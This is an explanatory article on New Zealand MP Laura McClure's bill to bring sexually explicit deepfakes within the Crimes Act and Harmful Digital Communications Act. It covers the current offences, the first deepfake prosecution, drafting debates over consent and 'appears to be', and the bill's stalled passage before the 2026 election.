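# New Zealand's sexual deepfake bill: Laura McClure's proposal and the debate over regulating AI

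## The image shown in Parliament and the gap in the law

The Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill would extend New Zealand criminal offences that Parliament wrote for real sexual images to cover sexually explicit deepfakes. These are images or videos made or altered with software so that a real, recognisable person appears naked or in a sexual act. Laura McClure, an MP for ACT, a small classical-liberal party then in the governing coalition, put the bill forward in 2025. It is a member's bill, meaning one from an MP who is not a minister, and it passed its first reading in May 2026.

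The term "deepfake" covers more than sexual material. Harvey (2025), in *A proposed curb on deepfake AI is a necessary step*, defines it as AI-generated images, video or audio that convincingly imitate a person's appearance or voice. This includes faked political speeches and scam calls in a relative's voice. Sexual deepfakes are often made with nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

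On Wednesday 14 May 2025, McClure stood up in Parliament with an A3 print of a deepfake she had made of herself and blurred. She told MPs that the picture showed her naked but was "not real", according to Walls (2025) in *Act MP*. She had found the website she used with a quick Google search and had made a series of fakes in under five minutes. According to The Spinoff's *Pornographic deepfakes are ruining lives. What are we doing about it?*, she only had to upload a photograph, and the site returned pictures of her naked in a bedroom, a bathroom and a kitchen. It also offered a tool to make her look more childlike. Walls noted that many of these sites only ask users to tick a box confirming that they are over 18 and have the consent of the person in the photograph.

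McClure wanted Parliament to restrict both the making and the sharing of sexual deepfakes without consent. She warned other MPs that the target could be their child, a colleague or a friend. She proposed adding a few lines to two existing Acts. Her demonstration proved that anyone can make these images, but it did not settle whether existing law already covered them. The statutes are more complicated on that point than most of the coverage suggested.

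### The offences already in force

Most of New Zealand's offences about intimate images depend on one defined term, "intimate visual recording". Parliament added the term to the *Crimes Act 1961* through the *Crimes (Intimate Covert Filming) Amendment Act 2006*, which was aimed at covert filming. Digital cameras had become common, and people were using them to film women in showers or up their skirts, as The Spinoff's *How were the alleged actions of the PM's press secretary not illegal?* explains.

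Section 216G of the Crimes Act defines an intimate visual recording as one, such as a photograph, videotape or digital image, "made in any medium using any device" without the subject's knowledge or consent. The recording must show a person who is in a place where they could reasonably expect privacy and who is naked, partly exposed, in underwear, in a sexual act, or washing, dressing or using the toilet. A recording shot from beneath or through a person's clothing also qualifies. Sections 216H to 216J make it a crime to make, possess or publish such a recording. The remaining sections, up to 216N, protect police, lawyers, unwitting network operators and the subject, and allow a court to order the recording's destruction.

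The second statute is the *Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015* (HDCA), New Zealand's main law on harmful online posts. Its definition of an intimate visual recording is nearly the same, except that it includes recordings made "with or without" the subject's knowledge or consent. The Act therefore covers a picture that a woman let her boyfriend take and that he posted after they separated.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Longest prison term |
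|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes Act, s 216H | Making an intimate visual recording of another person | Intention or recklessness | 3 years |
| Crimes Act, s 216I(1) | Possessing one in order to publish, export or sell it | Knowledge of what it is, or recklessness about that | 3 years |
| Crimes Act, s 216I(2) | Possessing one without reasonable excuse | Knowledge of what it is | 1 year |
| Crimes Act, s 216J | Publishing, importing, exporting or selling one | Knowledge of what it is, or recklessness about that | 3 years |
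| HDCA, s 22 | Posting any digital communication that harms its target | Intention to cause harm | 2 years |
| HDCA, s 22A | Posting an intimate visual recording without reasonable excuse | Knowledge that the subject has not consented, or recklessness about that | 2 years |

Section 22 of the HDCA is the only offence in the table that does not need an intimate visual recording at all. It applies to any digital communication, true or false, but the prosecution has to prove a good deal:

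- the defendant posted the communication intending it to cause harm to the victim;
- the post would have harmed an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position;
- the post did harm the victim.

"Harm" means serious emotional distress. Annoyance or embarrassment is not enough.

Section 22A, in force since 9 March 2022, drops all three requirements for intimate visual recordings. The offence is posting such a recording without a reasonable excuse, while knowing that the person shown has not consented or being reckless about whether they have. Because knowledge or recklessness is part of the offence, the prosecution must prove it. RNZ's *How would a move to criminalise pornographic deepfakes in New Zealand work?* (2025) overstates the change when it describes it as making the perpetrator prove that they had permission. Both sections carry the same maximum penalty for an individual, two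 years in prison or a $50,000 fine, and section 22 does not apply where section 22A does. Section 22A makes a case easier to prove, but only if the image fits the definition of an intimate visual recording.

The MPs who passed the 2022 reform knew about deepfakes. Louisa Wall, the Labour MP behind it, discussed them in 1News' *Louisa Wall on Revenge Porn* (2021) while a select committee of MPs, which hears public submissions on bills, was still considering her proposal. She said that under the HDCA's wording, "it has to be an actual recording of a person doing something". The committee was waiting for the Clerk of the House, Parliament's chief procedural adviser, to say whether it could add deepfakes to the bill or whether they would need separate legislation. Arran Hunt, a digital law specialist, told The Spinoff that he and many other submitters had asked for the definition of "intimate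 visual recording" to include synthesised images, but that the idea never got past the submissions stage. The 2022 amending Act added definitions of "post" and "victim" but left that one unchanged. The most likely explanation is a procedural limit on what the committee could add, though neither Wall's interview nor Hunt's account includes the Clerk's answer.

### A fake nude of a colleague

Suppose a man copies a 30-year-old colleague's portrait from the staff website, runs it through a nudification app, saves the fake nude on his phone and posts it to a group chat that includes four workmates but not her.

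He has made a digital image without her consent, which sounds like an offence under section 216H. But the definition also requires the recording to be of a person who is naked and in a private place, and the only camera involved photographed her clothed, at work, with her agreement. A prosecutor could point to the breadth of "any medium using any device" and to the bedroom that the software drew behind her, but it is hard to say that she was in a bedroom that does not exist. Harvey, a retired District Court judge, reads the HDCA's parallel definition as requiring a real-world subject, which would exclude an image made without a camera. If the fake is not an intimate visual recording, making and keeping it are not among the Crimes Act offences in the table, and the charge of publishing it fails for the same reason.

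Section 22A fails too. The colleague plainly did not consent, and he knew it. If the photograph were real, that would be almost enough to prove the case. Cassandra Mudgway, a senior law lecturer at Canterbury University, told RNZ that with a real image the only concern is whether someone shared it without consent, while a fake brings "all of these additional hurdles".

A prosecution would have to meet the tests in section 22. Posting is easy to show because the Act's definition includes sending untruthful information about someone to anyone by electronic means. A court would probably accept that an ordinary person in the complainant's position would suffer serious distress. Whether she did suffer it must be shown by evidence, and if she reacted with contempt, her composure may be used against the case. Tiffany Salmond, a sports presenter who found deepfake videos of herself circulating, told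 RNZ that she was shocked at first but did not feel ashamed or embarrassed, a statement that would arguably make her a weaker witness under this law.

Intention is the hardest part to prove. The man will say that it was a joke for his friends and that he never meant her to see it, and her absence from the chat supports him. Hunt believes people usually make these images for money, a laugh or attention, or because of peer pressure, and that "to cause harm is often not actually the reason they're doing it". The case against him would be stronger if he had sent the picture to her, or to her family with an abusive message.

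Since 26 May 2026, the Crimes Act has contained an offence of stalking and harassment, which gives prosecutors another option if he keeps posting. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence covers a pattern of at least two specified acts directed at a person within two years, by someone who knows the pattern is likely to cause fear or distress. The specified acts include publishing material that relates or purports to relate to the person, and the section names artificial intelligence as one possible means. Knowledge is easier to prove than intention, but a single post is still not enough. A court that convicts a stalker also has a specific power to order the destruction of intimate visual recordings, but that power uses the 2006 definition, so it would probably not cover the fakes either.

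The colleague also has a civil remedy. She can complain to Netsafe, the online safety organisation approved under the HDCA, which can investigate, negotiate and mediate. Once Netsafe has had a reasonable chance to deal with the complaint, she can apply to the District Court without a filing fee. The court can order him or the website's operator to take the image down if there has been a serious or repeated breach of the Act's communication principles, one of which is that a message should not be indecent or obscene. The breach must also have caused harm or be likely to cause it. The remedy does not depend on his motives, though the court considers his purpose as one factor. A takedown order does not recover copies that other people have saved.

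The law is different if the person in the picture is a child. The Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993 bans "objectionable" publications, including those that promote or support the sexual exploitation of children or young people, and it covers fabricated images as well as photographs. Making, distributing or knowingly possessing such material is a crime, whether or not the offender meant to distress anyone. Whether an image is objectionable still has to be judged case by case, and a plain nude is less certain to qualify than a depiction of a sexual act. But a teenager who makes a sexual fake of a classmate may already be committing a more serious offence than any in the table.

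### The first prosecution

The case that tested section 22 began in 2024, when a university student, Summer Murphy, received a friend request on the chat service Discord from an account with her name and a fake naked picture of her. *NZ makes first deepfake porn prosecution* (Higgins, 2025) used a pseudonym for Murphy, who was not yet free to use her name. Someone had taken photographs from her social media accounts, altered them and sent the results to her friends, their parents and a former boyfriend. He had also put them on a pornography site under her real name, where people downloaded some of them thousands of times. She said she lost a career opportunity because the images came up when someone searched for her.

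Summer Murphy's father, Barry, works in IT. He contacted an account that was sharing the pictures and sent its owner a link to a website he had built, which claimed to offer photographs of other people. The owner had to enter a mobile number to get a password. Summer Murphy checked the number against her contacts and recognised a former schoolmate who had once been interested in her. She rang him and he hung up. She rang again and asked whether he had shared the pictures because he felt rejected by her, and he said he had. The family took the confession to the police.

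Police charged the man in December 2024, and he pleaded guilty in September 2025 (Higgins, 2026, *'Yes, this kind of crime is sexual'*). He faced five charges under the HDCA's intent-to-harm offence. Four concerned young women whose pictures he had manipulated between June and October 2024, when he was 19. The fifth was for the harm to Barry Murphy, who appeared clothed beside his "naked" daughter in some of the images. On 22 May 2026, Judge Paul Murray sentenced the man in the North Shore District Court to 24 months' intensive supervision, with reparations still to be decided (Higgins, 2026, *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images*). The judge also ruled that the offending was sexual, which had been disputed. Murphy's daughter, who had heard that the man might escape conviction, was broadly content with the sentence and did not think prison was appropriate.

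Higgins reports that the police could prosecute only because the confession showed intent. That may be slightly too strong, since a court might infer intent from a man's sending such pictures to a woman's family. But the confession also established who he was, and the family, not the police, obtained it, using a decoy website that few victims' parents could build. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide how much evidence of intent is enough, so the case gives prosecutors little help when a defendant says he was joking. Higgins mentions no charge under the classification law, although some of the source photographs showed Murphy at 14 or 15.

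The conviction shows that sexual deepfakes were not simply legal in New Zealand. Posting one to hurt someone had been a crime since 2015, yet The Spinoff wrote in mid-2025, when the charges in the Murphy case were already before the court, that creating and sharing them was "in most cases, totally legal". That description is much more accurate for someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it, or who posts one without meaning harm. RNZ's wording, that nude deepfakes are "not explicitly a crime", is more accurate overall. After the sentencing, McClure overstated the gap in the law. Her statement, *First explicit deepfake sentencing*, said that victims have to rely on "legal loopholes and technicalities", but section 22 is the HDCA's general offence of causing harm online, and this was an ordinary use of it. Her stronger argument is that section 22 worked in one case, where the defendant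 confessed.

### How common the images are

Nobody has a good count of how many people in New Zealand are victims of sexual deepfakes. In mid-2025 The Spinoff reported that Netsafe was getting calls about pornographic deepfakes almost daily, and RNZ put the complaints for 2025 in the hundreds by early November. These figures are consistent with each other, but they measure how many people ask for help, which depends on who has heard of Netsafe and can face calling. McClure has described clusters in schools, including 15 girls at one school in North Canterbury and about 50 in one year group in Auckland. If those numbers are right, a few incidents could account for a large share of a year's victims but only a handful of complaints.

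Surveys are better at reaching people who never complain, but the available ones cover more than deepfakes. A 2019 Netsafe survey, which predates the current apps, found that 5 per cent of adults, or about 170,000 people, had experienced online image-based sexual abuse, a category that includes real photographs. Netsafe's *Online harm now disrupting daily life for many New Zealanders* (2026) gives results from its 2025 population survey, in which 38 per cent of people had received unwanted digital communications in the past year and 14 per cent said this had affected their daily lives. The survey included extra interviews with Māori and people aged 16 to 29, and its results were weighted to the 2023 census. But "unwanted digital communications" covers far more than sexual images, so neither percentage measures the rate of deepfake abuse.

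The Department of Internal Affairs says that New Zealand agencies received more than 20,000 reports in 2025 from the US-based National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 151 of them involved suspected AI-generated child sexual exploitation material, up from 21 in 2024. The sevenfold rise is striking even from a low base, although it may partly reflect better detection. The figure does not separate fakes of real children from pictures of children who do not exist.

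InternetNZ's *Deepfakes bill a good start* says the scale and growth of the problem in New Zealand are hard to estimate. Police records don't help with this, because when RNZ looked into it in November 2025, deepfake offending had no offence code of its own and police were not tracking how many offences involved the technology.

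## What the bill's wording would change

Most of the existing offences do not cover the fake nude of the colleague because no camera recorded her undressed. New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2025) would change that by widening the definition of an intimate visual recording. Only two of its six clauses change the law, and both widen this definition. The bill does not create an offence or set a penalty.

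Clause 4 adds a subsection to section 216G of the Crimes Act. The definition would also take in a visual recording that someone has "created, synthesised, or altered" without the subject's knowledge or consent, if it appears to show the subject:

- naked, or with their genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breasts exposed, partly exposed or covered only by underwear;
- engaged in an intimate sexual activity;
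- showering, using the toilet, or doing something else personal that involves dressing or undressing.

This list follows the existing one closely, but it leaves out the requirement that the person be somewhere they could reasonably expect privacy. It would therefore no longer matter whether the colleague counts as being in a bedroom that software generated. A fake set on a public street would also count, although a real photograph of the same scene generally would not. The amendments never mention AI, so they apply to a picture altered by hand as much as to the output of a nudification app. They do not cover sound, and InternetNZ's *Submission on “Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill”* (2026) asks for intimate audio fakes to be included, as New South Wales did in 2025.

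Clause 6 puts the same words into section 4 of the HDCA. Both clauses define the "subject" as an individual who "is, or appears to be, featured or depicted" in the recording. In the Crimes Act, that definition also applies to section 216N, which protects people who possess or publish recordings of themselves. A victim could therefore keep a fake as evidence, or show it to her employer, without committing an offence. A face-swap video might have two subjects, since the performer whose body appears in it is also "featured".

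The Act would start the day after Royal assent, the Governor-General's formal approval. Criminal law does not normally apply to past acts, so someone who had made a sexual deepfake a year earlier would not be guilty of making it. But possession continues, and the bill has no transitional period, so anyone who still had such an image on their phone when the Act began could be breaking the law.

### Making, keeping and sharing

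Widening the definition would expand the five existing offences that depend on it. The biggest change is that making a sexual fake of someone without their consent would become a crime, even if the maker never showed it to anyone. The bill's explanatory note describes the wrong as a violation of "self-ownership and personal autonomy", which on its face can occur without anyone else seeing the fake.

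For the man who made the fake of his colleague, and the workmates who received it, the position would change as follows.

| Conduct | Law now | Under the bill | Maximum penalty under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| He makes the fake | Probably no offence | Crimes Act, s 216H | 3 years in prison |
| He keeps it on his phone | Probably no offence | Crimes Act, s 216I(2), unless he has a reasonable excuse | 1 year in prison |
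| He keeps it in order to publish it | Probably no offence | Crimes Act, s 216I(1) | 3 years in prison |
| He posts it to the group chat | HDCA, s 22, with proof of intent and harm | Crimes Act, s 216J, or HDCA, s 22A | 3 years in prison under s 216J; 2 years or a $50,000 fine under s 22A |
| A workmate saves it, knowing that she never agreed to it | Probably no offence | Crimes Act, s 216I(2), unless the workmate has a reasonable excuse | 1 year in prison |

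Saying it was a joke would no longer be a defence, and the prosecution would not have to show that the colleague suffered serious distress. It would still have to prove that the picture appears to show her and that he had the state of mind each offence requires. If he were convicted under the Crimes Act, the court could order him to forfeit the phone or computer he used and order that the image be destroyed.

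A three-year sentence for making a fake would be moderate by international standards. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) found that more jurisdictions punish distribution than creation. England and Wales made intentional creation an offence in 2025, but only magistrates' courts can try it. South Korea allows up to seven years in prison.

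The bill adds nothing on threats. The Coalition for the Safety of Women & Children pointed out in *Deepfake Digital Harm & Exploitation Bill* (2026) that someone can now threaten to expose a woman even when she knows that no intimate picture of her exists. It asked the select committee to check whether current law covers threats made before any image exists. Section 22 of the HDCA may cover some of these cases, because a threatening message is a digital communication and is usually meant to frighten the victim. Victoria, in Australia, expressly includes threats in its deepfake offences.

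### Who "appears to be" in the picture

The committee had made no amendments by early August 2026, when the New Zealand Parliament's progress page for the bill, *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), still listed the original version. The submissions the committee received in June examine the drafting most closely.

The New Zealand Law Society, in *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), supports the bill's aim but thinks the words "appears to be" are too open to interpretation. In its example, X makes an intimate recording of Y and alters it with Y's permission. A third person, A, thinks the result looks like her. A's close friends would not mistake it for her, but classmates or colleagues might. The court could compare the recording frame by frame with photographs of A, ask whether it looks more like Y than A, or ask what a reasonable viewer would think. For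 the last test, it would also have to decide whether that viewer knows the two women well. These tests could produce different verdicts. The Law Society also asks which side has to prove that A is the subject.

The answer to that last question is probably the ordinary rule that the prosecution must prove every element of an offence unless Parliament provides otherwise. The offences' mental elements should also protect X, who had Y's permission and never thought about A. The uncertainty matters more when a man deliberately makes a fake of A, changes her hair and tattoos, and then insists that it shows nobody in particular.

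Other submitters worried instead that the definition would be too easy to escape. The Coalition thinks "appears to show the person" invites arguments about realism and image quality, and would ask whether a reasonable person would identify the subject as the individual depicted. In the Children's Commissioner's submission, *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill*, Mana Mokopuna asks the committee to keep "appears to be" and to reject any requirement that the image be photorealistic or the victim identifiable. It is right about photorealism, since a crude fake can still humiliate a 14-year-old. But if the victim need not be identifiable, a court would have no way to decide whose picture it is. Dexter, in *Deepfake bill gets unanimous support*, described the target as material purporting to depict "a real, identifiable person". The bill itself does not contain the word "identifiable",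 and a reasonable-person test would give courts the standard it lacks.

### Woolly underpants and body parts

One of the Law Society's examples is a video of a politician arguing for cutting the winter heating supplement for pensioners, altered so that he appears in long woolly underpants instead of trousers. Nothing about the video is sexual, but the definition includes a person whose pubic area or buttocks are "clad solely in undergarments", even if he is also wearing a jacket and tie. The present definition would be unlikely to cover the video, because a politician making a speech is not in a private place. The bill would remove the privacy requirement to cover nudification, so it would also cover this kind of joke.

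The Law Society suggests a defence for defendants who prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the material was "solely satire and/or political comment". Requiring defendants to prove this conflicts on its face with the presumption of innocence in the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act, but the Society expects courts to find that limit justified.

A satire defence is needed more in the Crimes Act than in the Harmful Digital Communications Act (HDCA). Section 22A of the HDCA already exempts people with a "reasonable excuse" for posting, and the Act requires courts to respect the Bill of Rights Act. The Crimes Act offences of making and publishing have no such exemption. A general satire defence would also be risky, because people who circulate sexual fakes of women in politics could call them political comment. The Law Society accepts that a ban on nude or sexualised images could well be justified.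 Limiting the defence to underwear images with no sexual content would be safer.

A separate bill before Parliament in June would have defined "female" in legislation as "a human biological female". The Law Society warns that the definition's reference to "female breasts" might then exclude a fake showing a trans woman's bare breasts. It adds that offenders might put male genitals on a picture of a woman to escape the law, but this should fail because exposed genitals qualify whatever their sex. The gap is therefore limited to topless images of trans women who are otherwise clothed.

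The current definition also covers intimate areas recorded from beneath or through clothing, but the bill does not extend that part to fakes. The Privacy Commissioner's office pointed out the omission and suggested that the committee consider extending it. The gap may be small in practice, because a fake "upskirt" picture of a recognisable woman would usually fit the first item on the new list, which has no privacy requirement. A faceless close-up posted with her name is less clearly covered, because the picture alone may not appear to show her.

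### Consent to the picture and consent to posting it

The bill would extend the HDCA's definition of an intimate visual recording only to fakes made "without the knowledge or consent" of the subject. Suppose a woman and her boyfriend make a sexual fake of her together, and he posts it after they separate. Because she knew about the fake and agreed to it, it would not be an intimate visual recording, and prosecutors would still have to prove under section 22 that he meant to harm her. If it were a photograph, section 22A would apply, because the existing definition covers recordings made "with or without" consent.

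The drafting probably went wrong because the bill uses the same wording for two Acts. "Without the knowledge or consent" suits the Crimes Act, whose offences began as a response to covert filming, but not the HDCA, where the wrong is the posting. The Helen Clark Foundation (2026), a policy think tank, asked for one amendment, so that the HDCA covers fakes "made with consent but shared without consent". Netsafe (2026) supplied replacement text that uses the "with or without" wording.

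Netsafe also feared that a defendant might rely on the victim's consent to the original, innocent photograph. That argument looks weak, since the bill concerns consent to the created or altered recording. The wording is less clear when a blackmailer tells a woman what he is about to make. She knows about the fake but has not agreed to it, and a court could read "without the knowledge or consent" as covering her case or not. Netsafe's wording would end both arguments in the HDCA. The Coalition asked for the same change without limiting it to that Act. Extending it to the Crimes Act would be a mistake, because making a recording is itself an offence there, and a couple who made a fake by agreement would be committing a crime.

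Neither Act identifies who can consent on someone else's behalf. The Law Society gives the example of a parent who lets an advertiser digitally remove a child's outer clothing from a video to sell children's underwear. It asks whether a parent can give that consent, and whether consent has to be informed.

The HDCA has an age rule only for posting. Under section 22A(2), a person under 16 cannot consent to the posting of an intimate visual recording of themselves. Mana Mokopuna wants to raise the age to 18, to match the law on child sexual abuse material. This would also spare 16- and 17-year-olds from questions in court about whether they had agreed. But the change would apply to real photographs as well as fakes, so a 17-year-old who sent a friend an intimate picture of his girlfriend, with her agreement, could not rely on that agreement if police charged him.

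Raising the age would not help a child who agreed to let someone make a fake. If a 14-year-old lets a friend make one for a dare and the friend then posts it, the image falls outside the bill's definition, so the court would not get as far as applying the age rule. ECPAT NZ, which campaigns against child sexual exploitation, objects to the bill's reliance on lack of consent in *Strengthening the definition of intimate visual recording* and asks for the bill to address minors explicitly. Netsafe's amendment would also solve this part of the problem, because the age rule would then apply to the posting.

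### Getting the image taken down

Most victims want the image removed first, as the Privacy Commissioner's office had also told MPs in 2021. Prosecution is slow, and not everyone wants to go to court. Section 24 of the HDCA offers online content hosts, such as websites and apps, protection from civil and criminal proceedings over a user's post if they follow a set process:

1. The complainant, or Netsafe for her, sends the host a notice that identifies the post and explains why it is unlawful, or why it breaches a communication principle and has caused harm. She can withhold her identity from the poster.
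2. The host has 48 hours to pass the notice on. If it cannot reach the poster, it must remove the post within the same 48 hours.
3. The poster then has 48 hours to respond. If he agrees to removal, or sends no valid response, the host must take the post down.
4. If he validly objects, the host must leave the post up and tell the complainant. She would then need a court order to force its removal.

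A fake can therefore stay online for up to four days even if the poster never replies. The Privacy Commissioner's summary gives 48 hours from when the host receives the complaint, but leaves out the poster's own 48 hours to reply. These steps are conditions of legal protection, so a host can still delete the image immediately under its own terms of use.

Victims of deepfakes can already use this process, but the bill would strengthen their position by increasing the host's legal risk. Under the Crimes Act, "publishing" includes storing a recording where other people can access it, and the exception for service providers covers only those who do not know or suspect what the recording is. A host that ignored a credible notice about a fake would struggle to rely on that exception, so hosts would have more reason to seek the protection in section 24.

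The bill might also discourage objections. A valid objection must include the poster's name, telephone number, physical address and email address. The host cannot pass these on to the complainant without the poster's consent or a court order, but few people would want to identify themselves as the poster of an image that was illegal to post. If the poster does object, the image can stay online and the host keeps its protection. The Privacy Commissioner's office called for wider work on whether the process suits synthetic media, though it considered this outside the bill's scope. A notice under section 24 covers only the specific content it identifies, and Netsafe noted that people can edit, regenerate and repost fakes across many services.

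In a prosecution under section 22A, the criminal court can also order the defendant to take the image down while the case is still under way, and to apologise if it finds the offence proved. It cannot make these orders in a prosecution under section 22. The wider definition would therefore let a victim of a fake image seek its removal within the criminal case instead of bringing a separate civil one.

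### When the maker is a child

In one complaint Netsafe received in the 2025 financial year, a student had used AI tools to make and share intimate images of classmates. Mana Mokopuna says young people often make such images for entertainment or status, without understanding the law. The bill has no special rules for young people, so the general youth justice system would apply to them.

Under the Oranga Tamariki Act 1989, which governs child welfare and youth justice, police can prosecute children under 14 only for the most serious crimes, and none of the offences here qualifies. A 12-year-old who made a fake might face a police warning, or a family group conference where relatives, officials and the victim discuss what should happen. Charges against people aged 14 to 17 normally go to the Youth Court, which can discharge a charge even after finding it proved. Under the HDCA, the court can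 still order the young person to remove the images and publish an apology after such a discharge.

A parent can seek a civil takedown order on a child's behalf without waiting for a prosecution, and so can a school principal if the student agrees. Such an order may be more useful than the criminal law when the deepfake's maker is under 14.

The bill would greatly extend older teenagers' criminal liability. A 15-year-old who tried a nudification app on a classmate's photograph and deleted the result without showing anyone would have committed an offence that carries up to three years in prison for an adult. The police would largely decide whether that led to a warning or a Youth Court charge.

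## How the parties responded and how far the bill got

Every party voted for McClure's bill at its first reading in May 2026, a year after she lodged it. But it almost certainly lapsed when the parliamentary term ended on 1 October, as unfinished bills do. Much of the delay came from the way New Zealand's Parliament handles members' bills.

### Routes to a first reading

The government controls most of the House's time. Members' bills get priority only every second Wednesday, and they share those days with local and private bills. An MP proposes a bill by lodging a notice with the House Office and supplying a copy, which then appears on Parliament's website, but this does not guarantee a debate. According to New Zealand Parliament's page for McClure's proposal, the Order Paper, the House's agenda, must hold at least eight members' bills awaiting first reading on each members' day. When a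 space opens, Parliament fills it by a ballot nicknamed the "biscuit tin", and a bill can wait years to be drawn.

An MP can skip the ballot if at least 61 MPs outside the executive sign in support of the bill. Ministers and parliamentary under-secretaries may sign, but they do not count toward the 61. The government can also adopt a member's bill as its own, which gives the bill government time and usually a majority.

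On 10 May 2025, two days before she lodged the bill, McClure announced in ACT's *New bill targets sexually explicit deepfakes* (2025) that she was writing to the Minister of Justice, Paul Goldsmith, to ask the government to adopt it. Goldsmith belonged to the centre-right National Party, which led the coalition. It is unclear how he replied, or why the government left the bill with McClure. In October the Otago Daily Times' *Getting real about fake images* still described adoption as "not beyond the realm of possibility", which suggests that no minister had publicly ruled it out. The newspaper pointed out that National had already backed a bill from one of its own MPs, Catherine Wedd, to allow only people over 16 to use social media.

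McClure's attempt to skip the ballot fell far short. New Zealand Parliament lists 16 supporters, but six were ACT members of the executive, whose support didn't count. The other ten were five ACT members, including McClure, and five from Te Pāti Māori, an opposition party that campaigns for Māori rights and self-determination. She needed another 51, a number she could not have reached without support from National or Labour, the largest opposition party.

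On 7 August, ACT (2025) announced Te Pāti Māori's formal support for the bill. McClure acknowledged that the two parties seldom agree and credited the Te Pāti Māori MP Hana-Rawhiti Maipi-Clarke with working constructively on the issue. In the same release, she answered people who thought the current law was enough by saying that there had been no prosecutions so far that year for publishing an intimate visual recording.

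This was weak evidence for her case. Her bill assumes that fakes are not intimate visual recordings, so the number of prosecutions for publishing such recordings doesn't show how many people who made fakes went unpunished. The charges over the fakes of Summer Murphy were already before the court under a different offence. If anything, the figure raises a doubt about the bill, because police who rarely charge people with an offence over real photographs may rarely do so over fakes.

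McClure raised the bill in the House again on 22 October 2025, complaining that it "could sit there for ever". It came out of the ballot the next day. New Zealand Parliament's *Members’ bills ballot for Thursday, 23 October 2025* (2025) lists 76 entries, of which two were drawn, McClure's and Wedd's, so each entry had about a one-in-38 chance. A bill from Labour's Reuben Davidson on the duties of internet services was also in the ballot but was not drawn, so luck played a large part in which online safety proposals MPs would debate.

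### From one declared supporter to a unanimous vote

On the day of the ballot, 1News asked each party about the bill, and only Te Pāti Māori confirmed its support, according to *Attempt to close deepfake porn loophole to go before Parliament* (2025). ACT almost certainly supported it too, since 11 of its MPs had signed up. National, Labour, the Greens and New Zealand First, a nationalist party in the coalition, had not committed themselves. They did not necessarily oppose the bill, and some may not have discussed it yet.

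The first-reading debate began on the evening of 29 April 2026 and finished on 20 May, after a three-week wait for more members' time. The bill passed its first reading unanimously. According to Dexter, McClure said it would not extend to satire, art or legitimate uses of AI. The bill's wording does not fully support that assurance, since it could cover a joke video of a politician in long underwear.

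Goldsmith welcomed the bill on behalf of National and linked it to the stalking offence that was about to take effect. He said his party had "zero tolerance" for this kind of harassment, particularly of women, and wanted to send a clear message. He also called the conduct "what will become, a crime", so he apparently expected the bill to become law.

Labour's Camilla Belich said the case for legislation had become stronger as the technology became more sophisticated and widespread. Maipi-Clarke said the world had underestimated how fast the internet was moving and that legislation had to move with it. David Wilson of New Zealand First called the conduct "abhorrent" and wanted offenders to face the full force of the law, but said an independent online safety regulator would be vital. That was the closest thing to a reservation in Dexter's account, though Wilson was calling for further measures,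 not objecting to the bill. The Greens also voted for the bill, but Dexter quotes none of their MPs.

It is less clear what had changed since October. The stalking law was new, and an inquiry into online harm to young people had produced the proposal for a regulator. The first deepfake prosecution had drawn attention, but it does not explain the timing well, because the defendant had already pleaded guilty when the parties declined to commit, and the judge sentenced him two days after the vote. A simpler explanation is that the ballot forced the parties to take a position, and none of them saw a good reason to vote against the bill.

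McClure said young men who make fakes of classmates probably think it is "a bit of a laugh", and she wanted them to know that "every single party in this Parliament says that it should be illegal". That slightly overstates what the vote committed the parties to, because a first reading sends a bill to a select committee, and a party that supports it then can still oppose it later or insist on changes. None of the speeches Dexter quotes suggests that any party planned to do so.

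### A report due after the election

The bill went to the Social Services and Community Committee, which called for submissions on 22 May and closed them on 19 June. Parliament told the public in its notice that the bill would prohibit posting altered or synthesised recordings of other people without their consent. The notice did not mention making or possessing them. Readers who followed the link to the bill could have learned from its explanatory note that it covered those too, but only if they knew the Crimes Act sections cited there.

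Netsafe strongly supported the bill, and other submitters backed its aim. Several also wanted amendments, particularly to the wording on consent. A quick report recommending no changes would have left those problems for MPs to fix at a later stage.

McClure appeared before the committee on 22 July. She said police found it hard to prosecute people for creating and sharing explicit deepfakes because they had to prove intent to cause harm, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026). She said that in some of the cases she knew of, police "don't tend to take this any further". She acknowledged the conviction in the Murphy case but said it had depended on the victim's family.

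McClure's account of police practice is plausible, but it rests on cases that people brought to her, and people whose complaints police did not pursue are more likely to write to an MP. Police had no count of deepfake offences, so there was no national figure to compare her account with. A decision to drop a case also does not show that intent was the obstacle. Police may have been unable to identify the person behind an anonymous account, which a wider definition would not fix. McClure also called her bill a "first step" and asked MPs to consider wider reform.

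The committee's report was due on 19 November, 12 days after the election and seven weeks after the term ended. The bill could become law before the election only if the committee reported months early and the House found time for a second reading, a detailed examination by all MPs and a third reading. On 3 August the bill was still with the committee, according to New Zealand Parliament.

By September, there was little chance of finding that time. On 3 September, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Hansard* (2026), the official record of debates, the Green MP Ricardo Menéndez March said Parliament had lost members' days because of the government's use of urgency, which lets the government push its own bills ahead of other business. He asked whether there would be a members' day in the next sitting block, and Louise Upston, the Leader of the House, answered "No."

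### When the term ended

On 23 September, Parliament sat for the last time before the 2026 election. Phil Smith of RNZ counted more than 60 unfinished bills, according to *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026), an article on the AI-powered news site NEWS WIRE. Of these, 25 were still in select committee and 41 were on the Order Paper waiting for debate. The article names several of the bills, but not McClure's.

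It is therefore uncertain whether the committee reported before the term ended. An early report would have moved the bill from the first group to the second, but the bill would still have lapsed unless it passed all its remaining stages between early August and 23 September. There is no sign that it did.

Neither of the other two routes would necessarily have saved McClure's bill. According to NEWS WIRE's *Modern slavery bill passes select committee with nine sitting days left* (2026), the Modern Slavery Bill, sponsored jointly by Belich and National's Greg Fleming, was the first to skip the ballot under the 61-MP rule. It had its first reading in April 2026 and its committee reported on 31 August, but it also ran out of time. Unlike McClure's bill, it did not have unanimous support, because ACT opposed it.

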